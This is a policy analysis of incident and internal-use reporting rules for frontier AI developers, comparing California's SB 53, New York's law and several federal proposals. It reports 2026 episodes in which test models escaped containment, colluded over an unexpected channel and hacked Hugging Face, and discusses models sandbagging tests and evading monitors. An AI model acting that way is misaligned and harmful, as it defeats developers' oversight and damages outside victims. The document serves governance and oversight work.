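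Cal OES could narrow this gap without new legislation. SB 53 requires it to create the mechanism for submitting summaries, and the office could use a form with fields for each model's name, the date staff first used it and the access it has. Developers might refuse to fill in these fields because the law requires only a summary. The office could at least see from a blank field what to ask about, which it cannot learn from a summary that was not meant to cover the subject.

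### Did the 2026 break-ins have to be reported?

In late July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of two advanced models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The models escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company's servers, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to its test.

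This case is close to what legislators feared from internal use. The models had weaker safeguards than a product would have, they acted without instructions from a person, and the developer was slow to notice. But the case does not fit the definition of a critical safety incident well.

| Reportable event under SB 53 | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury | No known injury |
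| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No known harm near the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

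Only the last category can apply before anyone is hurt. Whether it applied here depends on three questions. The first is whether the models deceived OpenAI, since a model can break through a barrier without hiding anything. The second is whether the exemption for tests applies. The law exempts only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, so the exemption should not cover everything that happens during a safety test, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. The third is whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Two models attacked a real company on their own, which is some evidence of that, but the law does not specify how much is enough.

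LawAI considers the answer "far from clear". *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Cal OES took the narrower view and said the incident did not meet the threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local, the news site that published the article, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

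That is a fair description of the law, and an office that received a report of every minor breach might miss the serious ones. But few people would call this breach minor. LawAI argues that governments need to observe real incidents to settle disagreements about the risks and prepare for later ones. Incidents that cause no injuries are especially useful for this, because officials can learn from them with little harm done. The September 2025 amendments worked against this by confining some categories to events that cause harm.

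The other break-ins that came to light that summer raise the same difficulty. Anthropic examined four cases in which its models had entered real systems during tests, and reported in September that it had found no attempt at concealment. If that is right, even the deception category would not cover these cases, although Anthropic judged the models' behaviour reckless.

New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because it applies to the same list of events. A deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so whether it is 72 hours or 15 days makes little difference if discovery takes months. *Executive Order N-9-26*, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, refers to AI agents that hacked other companies undetected, in some instances for months.

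The European Code would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in better. Kwon and Casper report that developers must notify the authorities of "serious cybersecurity breaches" at any stage of a model's life, even if they never release it. The break-in fits that description, and nobody would need to show an injury. The duty would still apply only if the developer had signed the Code and the model fell within the Act.

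Cal OES may have learned something about the break-ins in another way. A developer that reassessed the risks of internal use afterwards would have to include that assessment in its next summary. But the summary might reach the office months later, and the law does not require it to describe the break-ins. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators, who had agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

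The attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act without a notice because the hack had a victim outside the company and the story was public. He opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). If the models had instead broken into another part of OpenAI's own network, there would have been no outside victim like Hugging Face to notice.

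### California's first year

Cal OES has set up the reporting channel that SB 53 requires, a portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The portal accepts incident reports from developers and the public, and internal-use summaries from large developers. The office does not appear to have published how many of either it has received, so the public cannot tell whether every large developer has filed its summaries, or whether some have chosen a yearly schedule instead of a quarterly one.

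From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor an annual report on critical safety incidents, without naming the companies. These reports will provide the first official figures, but they do not have to cover the internal-use summaries. If the office has applied its view of the Hugging Face case consistently, the first report may contain very few incidents, even though, by the governor's count, AI models escaped their test environments dozens of times during the year it covers.

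Outsiders have been able to check compliance with the parts of the law that require public disclosure. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised to publish, including ones on loss of control, and said this might violate SB 53 (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation may be wrong, but the group could make it because it could compare OpenAI's public commitments with what the company had published. Nobody outside the state government can check an internal-use summary this way.

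The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reviewed the law's first year in November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The review supports the law's "trust but verify" approach but says California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and must strengthen its ability to evaluate models. It treats some basic matters as undecided, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

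The writers have first-hand knowledge of the subject, which is a strength but also a reason for some caution. The lead writer, Scott Singer, helped lead the 2025 report for the governor that recommended this approach. One contributor has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it a month after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom followed on 18 September with an order giving the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on changes to the law, including whether to extend the definition of a critical safety incident to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those companies had recently reported. He also asked whether independent experts should verify the risk assessments developers must file.

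The agency published its recommendations two days after the deadline. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting and require independent testing during training and development as well as at release. They also call for transparency about AI that automates AI research, which is where internal models may matter most. Until the legislature enacts the recommendations, a developer whose model breaks into another company without injuring anyone can argue that it has nothing to report.

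## What further notice is proposed, and when would it be due?

Researchers and campaigners have proposed notices of internal use that would come sooner than California's and New York's summaries, or contain more. OpenAI, Anthropic and members of Congress have also made proposals. The proposals differ mainly in whether the developer must act before internal use starts, within days of a change or at fixed intervals. Several would not cover a model that the company uses only internally, and only some would let a government stop a deployment.

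### A report on each new internal model

Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose the earliest deadline. They want companies to write a system card before deploying a model internally. Developers already publish such cards when they release a model. The internal card would describe the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards, and it would go to cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

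Stix and colleagues addressed their recommendations to companies, so a developer could ignore them. An agency that received a worrying card would also gain no power to act on it. They suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in return for this openness. That might appeal to a company short of electricity, but one with something to hide could refuse.

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Delaney and colleagues want a risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. To decide whether a report is due, the developer would ask three questions:

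1. Is the system riskier than anything the company has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been through a new kind of training that makes unintended goals harder to rule out.
2. Does the last safety case still hold? A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If the risk has risen since the last report, or the company has no safety case, an update is due within 14 days.
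3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer sends a routine one even if little has changed.

The developer would present evidence about means, motive and opportunity, both for a misbehaving model and for a malicious employee.

| | Misbehaving model | Malicious employee |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Test scores, contribution to the company's own research, ability to hide its reasoning | How much more the model helps with an attack than public models do |
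| Motive | Behaviour when it seems to be unobserved, cheating on tasks | Staff vetting, records of security violations |
| Opportunity | Permissions, monitoring, tests of the safeguards | Number of people with access, logging |

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken first, because a later model may be able to carry out attacks that today's cannot. After the break-ins of 2026, few developers could still argue that their best models cannot hack. A developer would then have to rely on evidence that the model is not inclined to cause harm, which is harder to obtain because models sometimes behave well only when they detect that they are being tested.

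The guide also asks developers to present the best arguments against their own conclusions and to give reasons for leaving out any evidence. A regulator could then tell whether a missing test was irrelevant or the company had skipped it, whereas nobody can tell what a blank box on a New York layoff form means.

The guide is a voluntary standard for writing the reports that state and European laws already require. It gives governments no new power to stop a model. Since the update may arrive 14 days late, staff could already be using the model when the regulator first reads about it.

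The burden on developers is an obvious objection to frequent reports. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the most relevant tests need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. They suggest that developers report scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, and point out that developers already run these tests for public releases. Delaney and colleagues would let a company reuse recent results and report only on its riskiest model.

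Money is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Safety specialists' time is probably scarcer, because the people who write the report may also be the ones who test the model.

### Filings modelled on securities law

On 10 August, shortly after the summer's break-ins became public, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) released a plan for a federal law. The plan borrows from the rules for publicly traded American companies, which file two kinds of report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) during the year.

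A company files a 10-Q, a report containing its accounts, after each of the first three quarters of its financial year. Large companies must file it within 40 days of the quarter's end. Companies use the 8-K to report events that investors should not have to wait to hear about, and it is usually due within four business days of the event. The SEC's list of these events includes bankruptcy, a change of auditor, the departure of a chief executive and, since 2023, a cyberattack that the company judges to be material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. If a chief executive resigned on Monday 2 March, the company would have to tell investors by that Friday, while its accounts for the same quarter might not appear until May.

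Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* applies the same two-part system to automated AI research. Each developer would report every quarter on how much of its research and development is done by AI. It would also have to report any material change between quarterly reports within four business days of discovering it.

The plan would cover companies that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A well-funded start-up that sells nothing is exempt from California's internal-use summaries because the state uses a revenue test, but a spending test would include it.

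The filings would rely on figures that an inspector could check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person examines. Developers would also have to show that reviewers can step in before the output feeds into further research, have enough information, and don't face more output than one person can assess. An engineer who approved 2,000 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each, so the company could truthfully report that a human had reviewed them all and still fail this requirement.

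An unclear trigger could weaken ARI's plan. Under the securities rules, most 8-K events are easy to recognise, such as a chief executive's resignation. But a "material change" in automation is a matter of judgement, like the materiality of a cyberattack, and the company would judge it first. ARI leaves the detailed definitions to the regulator, which could make the trigger clearer by listing events that require a filing, such as the first time an AI system starts a large training run without human approval.

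Investors, journalists and rival companies check securities filings for mistakes. The AI filings would be confidential, apart from summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight, and a yearly report that combines the developers' figures. Government staff would therefore have to find almost every mistake themselves.

The four-day rule is also limited to research automation. A new internal model that was far better at hacking would not trigger it unless the model also changed how the company did its research. For risks like hacking, ARI would require each developer to state in its published safety framework when it will notify federal authorities, and would have the regulator set minimum standards for those frameworks.

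ARI defines "deployment" to include internal use, and senior officials could order a developer to halt it in an emergency. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. Suppose a developer discovers a material change on a Monday and files on the Friday, and an official orders a halt at five that afternoon. The government would have until five on the following Monday to go to court, which gives it one weekend to assemble its case, and most of the evidence would be at the company.

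The plan would not penalise developers for a truthful disclosure alone, and it would protect those that corrected their own mistakes in good faith. They would therefore have less reason to leave things out than employers in New York City, whose published audits can help rejected applicants sue them. Developers would still have some reason to understate, because a truthful filing could lead to an inspection or a halt.

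### Proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Congress

In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It would make developers submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

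A model that never left the company would not need this evaluation. OpenAI's plan would cover internal use less directly, by requiring companies to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists three core elements for state laws: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. It does not list a notice that internal use has begun.

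The plan would also replace state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026), in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that Congress could override those laws years before CAISI is ready. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and the plan does not define "severe risk", which several of its duties depend on. Khan compares this with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after it passed, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

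This supports keeping the state laws until their replacement works, but it does little to justify delaying disclosure. Khan considers transparency the easiest part of the plan to start, because companies already publish frameworks and reports that Congress could use as templates. The law would still need to specify what each report contains, when it is due and who receives it. Khan also suggests that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator, which could then check what they have blacked out.

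Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which came eight days after OpenAI's plan, would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators, and disclose results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis. Governments could block deployments that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

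Anthropic also proposes requiring a report within 15 days when a model subverts its own controls, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's 19-page AI framework*. On that description, the duty would fit the Hugging Face break-in better than California's law does, because it would apply even if nobody was hurt. It is less clear whether a government could block internal use. That depends on whether "deployment" includes internal use, as it does in ARI's plan but not in California's law.

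Members of Congress have introduced several bills. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over materials such as code and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system commercially, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it did. The department might therefore learn about a model before its release, but the ban would probably do little to stop a company from using the model internally.

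A House bill from June 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Another Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). As of early December, there was no sign that any of these had become law.

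The federal government currently relies on voluntary notice, which covers only releases. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an executive order in June asked companies to submit models for safety testing for 30 days before general release, a period reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying. Although notice is voluntary, ARI says that the administration regularly prevents releases, on criteria it has not specified. In September, ARI and other groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

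The main proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | When notice is due | Who receives it | Does it reach internal use? | Could government stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Before internal use | Cleared staff and government agencies | Yes | No |
| Delaney and colleagues | Within 14 days of a significant rise in risk, and every three months | Regulators, with a public summary | Yes | No |
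| ARI | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change | A federal regulator | Yes | Yes, for 72 hours, then through a court |
| OpenAI | Before release | CAISI | Only through reports on self-improvement | No |
| Anthropic | Ongoing, and within 15 days of a model subverting its controls | Government | Probably for incidents | Yes, but perhaps not internal use |
| Risk Evaluation Act | On request, and before deployment | Department of Energy | Probably for information, not for the ban | Yes, if the developer refuses to take part |

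### When would officials have heard about Mythos Preview?

If a developer reports every 91 days, there is only a 46 per cent chance that a reporting period will end during 42 days of internal use like Mythos Preview's. A report would have the same chance of arriving before the announcement only if the developer filed it on the day the period ended. If the developer had 14 days to write the report, the period would have to end in the first 28 days of internal use, and the chance would drop to 31 per cent. If the regulator copied the 40 days that large companies get for their quarterly accounts, the period would have to end in the first two days, and the chance would be about 2 per cent. ARI leaves filing deadlines to the regulator, whose choice could determine whether quarterly reports give any advance notice.

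The chance also depends on how long the company keeps the model in-house. If it used a model for three weeks, there would be a 23 per cent chance of a cut-off falling in that time, while six months of use, as with GPT-4 at OpenAI, would always include at least one. Cut-offs could be no more than 42 days apart if one had to fall within every 42-day period.

The table compares the proposals using the actual dates. Internal use began on Tuesday 24 February 2026, and the announcement came on 7 April. The table assumes that each rule was in force and that Anthropic considered the model a large enough change to report.

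| Rule | Notice due | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | 24 February | 42 days before the announcement |
| Four business days after a material change | 2 March | 36 days before |
| 14 days after a significant rise in risk | 10 March | 28 days before |
| Quarter ending 31 March, filed the same day | 31 March | 7 days before |
| Same quarter, filed 40 days later | 10 May | 33 days after |

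All the event-based rules would have informed officials at least four weeks before the public. The earliest notice would have contained the least detail, because two more weeks of use would have revealed more about the model. Waiting for that detail would have left officials uninformed for those two weeks.

Under a capability trigger, by contrast, notice is due when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used operating systems. The House bill on dangerous capabilities takes roughly this approach, and so do the thresholds that ARI wants in safety frameworks. Officials would receive fewer notices, because a new model without dangerous capabilities would not require one.

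The date would then depend on when the developer ran the test. Officials could hear about a dangerous ability before anyone used the model for work if the developer tested it during training, but not until the 30th day of internal use if the developer waited until then. Delaney and colleagues warn that a model may also deliberately do badly on a test, in which case the notice might never fall due. A capability trigger is much stronger if the law also sets a deadline for the test, such as before the first employee uses the model, which would combine it with an event trigger.

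### How small changes can escape notice

Event triggers work best when a developer switches from one model to a much better one, and less well for the small, frequent updates that Kwon and Casper describe. Suppose a developer updates its internal model every week for a 13-week quarter, and each update lets the model do 5 per cent more research than the last. By the end of the quarter, the model does 89 per cent more research than at the start (1.05¹³ ≈ 1.89). How often the developer has to report this depends on the threshold and on the baseline used for comparison.

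| The developer compares each version with | Threshold | Notices in 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The previous week's version | 10% | 0 |
| The version in its last notice | 10% | 6 |
| The version in its last notice | 50% | 1 |

Under the first rule, the developer could nearly double its model's output without owing a notice. Comparing output with its level at the last notice solves this, because small changes then add up. But with a low threshold, the developer would have to file every fortnight, which would take up its time and might make the important filings harder to spot among routine ones. With the higher threshold, the single notice would arrive in the ninth week, when the model's output was 55 per cent higher than at the start.

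Delaney and colleagues compare the risk with that in the previous report, which is the sounder approach. But they also say that a minor change, such as one new tool, does not by itself bring a system into scope. A developer that added ten tools one at a time might therefore never have to consider whether its safety case still held. They want the quarterly report partly because small changes can accumulate. ARI's plan does not specify the starting point from which a "material" change is measured, so the regulator would have to.

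Real changes are also harder to add up than percentages, because a new tool, permission to work overnight without supervision and access to the training servers have no common unit. A list of events would be easier to apply to such changes than a threshold, because an engineer knows whether a model has access to the training servers without estimating how much more dangerous that makes it.

### Measuring automated AI research

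A threshold also requires a measure. ARI singles out research automation for its filings because it could speed up every other risk, possibly faster than regulators can revise their standards. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes at least 14 measures of it and suggests that governments collect four of them confidentially: how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems subvert their controls, how companies divide their computing power, and how much of their spending goes on capital.

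Companies already publish some figures of this kind. On 18 November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. According to Udinmwen, the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

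| Proposed measure | Who proposes it | In OpenAI's November report? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI completes | Delaney and colleagues | Yes |
| Spending on AI compared with spending on researchers | Delaney and colleagues | Yes |
| How researchers divide their time | Chan and colleagues | Yes |
| Share of computing power that goes to autonomous work | ARI | No section on it |
| Share of AI output that a person reviews | ARI, Charnock and colleagues | No section on it |
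| Incidents in which AI subverts its controls | Chan and colleagues | No section on it |

OpenAI deserves some credit for including a 75 per cent failure rate, since a company that wanted only to advertise its agents would have left it out. But the report is mostly about how much work the agents do, and a regulator would also want to know how well people supervise them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says that Anthropic has published some information on its ability to oversee and intervene in its agents' work, but that neither company's figures show whether staff understand what the agents have produced.

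Voluntary figures are also hard to compare. Each company chooses what to measure and how, and can stop publishing when the results become awkward. A mandatory filing rule could require every company to report the same figures on the same date.

The figures may be misleading. In September OpenAI said its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that the figure measures how long the agents run, and that OpenAI has not shown a matching increase in scientific results. Researchers also ran more experiments, but they had much more computing power, so the increase may not be due to the agents. The agents also needed human help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight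 hours.

ARI proposes relying mainly on figures that an inspector can verify, with companies' own estimates of hours saved as a supplement. The verifiable figures also have limits. The share of computing power that goes to autonomous work does not measure the quality of that work, and a company might lower the share on paper by having a person approve each experiment without reading it.

An imperfect figure can still show a trend if the company calculates it the same way each time. Forecasters use layoff notices this way. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months. If it rose steadily, it gained about 3.3 percentage points a month, which would not have triggered a rule requiring notice of a ten-point jump in a single month. A regulator with quarterly figures would have seen a rise of about ten points each quarter.

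Nobody yet knows what value of these measures should cause concern. *Comprehension Audits* notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a level at which the measures would trigger limits. It is therefore too early to write an automatic limit into law. A duty to report needs no such level, and regulators would need several quarters of figures to set one sensibly. ARI argues that waiting has a downside too, because human oversight shrinks as automation grows. Its plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which limits the damage if the chosen measures prove useless.

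OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules in September, so the idea has support inside the industry. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that ARI's proposal was still attracting attention in October, while a government task force under Jay Clayton worked on how Washington should deal with developers.

### What if the filings leak?

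A regulator that received all these reports would hold the secrets of several rival companies in one place, which would make it an attractive target for spies. Charnock and colleagues warn that a competitor might learn of a new model long before its release. They also warn that news of one company moving most of its computing power to internal research might push others to do the same, and that details of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid being caught.

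The harm from a stolen filing would depend on what it contains. If a thief learned that people review 30 per cent of a company's AI-written code, the company would be embarrassed but not much less safe. A description of the actions its monitoring system misses would be far more dangerous. The objection is therefore stronger against the detailed reports that Stix and Delaney want than against most of ARI's quarterly figures.

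Delaney and colleagues propose a confidential annex to protect details about insider threats. They also advise companies to consider that an AI system might read their disclosures. ARI would require security that matches the sensitivity of the filings and would exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests. Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying publication of some facts and giving relative figures instead of exact amounts of computing power.

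Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect some of the figures as industry-wide totals. This would give companies limited confidentiality, because Khan counts only about five frontier developers, and each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the combined figure for the others. The total would also be less useful to a regulator, who could see that automation was rising but not which company to inspect.

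Charnock and colleagues concede that, even with confidentiality, the regulator itself may find a company's practices alarming. They think developers should accept this risk, since a problem found early is easier to fix than one that has already caused an accident.

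## Can the recipient check a notice and act on it?

A notice helps a regulator if it shows which systems are worth inspecting and the regulator can then inspect them. In Gujarat, India, factories paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and 29 per cent of the readings wrongly put a factory within the legal limit. American banks risked fines for reporting too little but not for reporting too much, and they filed more and more reports while prosecutions fell. California and New York rely on AI developers' own summaries of the risks from internal use, without the test results behind them. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

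### What is a notice worth?

Suppose employers in one state start using 1,000 new AI systems in a year, and 50 of the systems have a serious defect. Each defect will cause $100,000 of harm unless an inspector finds it first. Inspecting a system costs $10,000 and always finds the defect if there is one.

Without notices, the regulator cannot tell the systems apart. If it inspects none, the defects cause $5 million of harm, an average of $5,000 per system. Inspecting all of them would cost $10,000 per system, so the regulator does better to inspect none.

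Now suppose every employer must file a notice, and the answers raise concerns about 80 per cent of the defective systems and 10 per cent of the sound ones. The regulator inspects those 135 systems for $1.35 million and finds 40 defective ones. The ten it misses cause $1 million of harm. Inspections and harm together cost $2.35 million, or $2,350 per system, less than half the cost of inspecting none.

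| Situation | Systems inspected | Average cost per system |
|---|---|---|
| No notices | None | $5,000 |
| No notices | All 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Informative notices | The 135 flagged | $2,350 |
| Informative notices, but few inspectors | 50 of the 135 | About $4,020 |
| Informative notices, but no power to inspect | None | $5,000 |
| Every employer files the same text | None | $5,000 |

These notices are valuable because they change which systems the regulator inspects. An inspection is worth its cost if the chance of a defect is above 10 per cent. That chance is about 30 per cent for a flagged system and 1 per cent for any other. If every employer copies the same paragraph from its supplier, the chance returns to 5 per cent for every system, and the regulator has no reason to inspect any of them.

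Notices can also lose their value while still differing from one another. If employers with defective systems learned to write reassuring answers, the notices might flag only ten of the 50 defects. Inspecting the flagged systems would then cost slightly more than the harm it prevented. The same would happen if nervous employers raised concerns about 40 per cent of the sound systems, because the regulator would have to inspect 420 systems to find 40 defects.

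The result also depends on how much harm a defect does. If each defect caused $1 million of harm, inspecting only the flagged systems would cost $11,350 per system on average, while inspecting all of them would still cost $10,000, so the regulator should inspect them all. This is probably the case for frontier developers, since there are only a few of them and a catastrophe would cost far more than an inspection. Their notices would mainly help inspectors decide where to look first.

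### Paying auditors to tell the truth

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to make auditors' reports more honest. Since 1996, Gujarat had required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate from the regulator, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably never took the measurements. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and hardly reviewed them.

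The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to pay for real measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
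- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings more closely earned more.

In the plants that kept the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance, and many of these were just below the limit. The new system made such false readings 80 per cent less likely. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives and not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

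The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It could shut them down or cut off their electricity, so an honest report mattered to them. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system raise the estimate. Limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

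The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

The new system could improve audits only at plants that hired an auditor, and it did not lead more plants to file. Roughly three in ten filed no audit, with or without the reform, and these plants usually claimed to be exempt. Employers in New York City gave the same reason for not publishing bias audits.

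AI is also harder to audit than pollution. An engineer can measure a chemical against a fixed limit, and a second engineer can repeat the measurement. Auditors have no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to evade its developer's control, and the developer may have changed the model before anyone repeats a test. Developers could solve the second problem by keeping a copy of each version an auditor examines.

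### When banks report too much

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a customer is laundering money. A bank can face a large fine if it fails to report a transaction that later turns out to be criminal, but it faces no fine for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, used a mathematical model to show that if the fine is high enough, a cautious bank reports even transactions it considers probably innocent. In the extreme case, it reports everything, and investigators learn nothing from a report.

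American figures fit this prediction. In 2002 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines for failures to report, and in 2004 it imposed $35 million. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

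These are national totals, so they do not prove that excessive reporting caused the fall in prosecutions. Investigators may also have changed their priorities after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authority followed it up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This may be because an inspector can examine how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for failing to report only encourages it to report more.

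Takáts suggests lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. A regulator can also object to bad reports directly. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, argued that one firm's regular "unsubstantiated" reports showed poor internal organisation, according to White & Case's *"Unsubstantiated" suspicious transaction reports*.

Frontier developers are unlikely to send too many reports soon. If there are about five of them, as Khan estimates, they will send a state about 20 quarterly summaries a year, which one official could read. California could also require developers to report many more incidents without coming close to the number of reports that banks file. Like the factories in Gujarat, a developer has more reason than a bank to hide a problem, because it reports on itself while a bank reports on its customers.

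Long filings are a more realistic concern. Takáts cites research showing that the average annual report of a large American company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. Filings modelled on securities law, like those in the plan by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), could also grow as lawyers add warnings to protect the company.

There are many more ordinary employers. If every employer had to notify a regulator whenever it adopted an AI system, and faced a heavy fine for failing to do so, the regulator could receive thousands of notices about spam filters and spell checkers. Employers already file more WARN notices than the law seems to require.

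### Who checks a developer's summary?

California and New York require summaries of developers' risk assessments but not the underlying test data, and neither state has a mechanism for independent verification, as Kwon and Casper point out. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see a plant's monitoring data in real time.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why an honest summary may not be enough. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found an unexpected way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. The day before the break-in, OpenAI could have told a regulator in good faith that the agents were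 isolated. An official who read this would have had no reason to doubt it, because finding the flaw required testing the isolation.

Illinois's audits will be the first attempt to require regular outside checks of large frontier developers. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the audits' value will depend on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone repeats part of the work. An auditor has a reason to avoid finding problems if the developer can replace it for reporting them.

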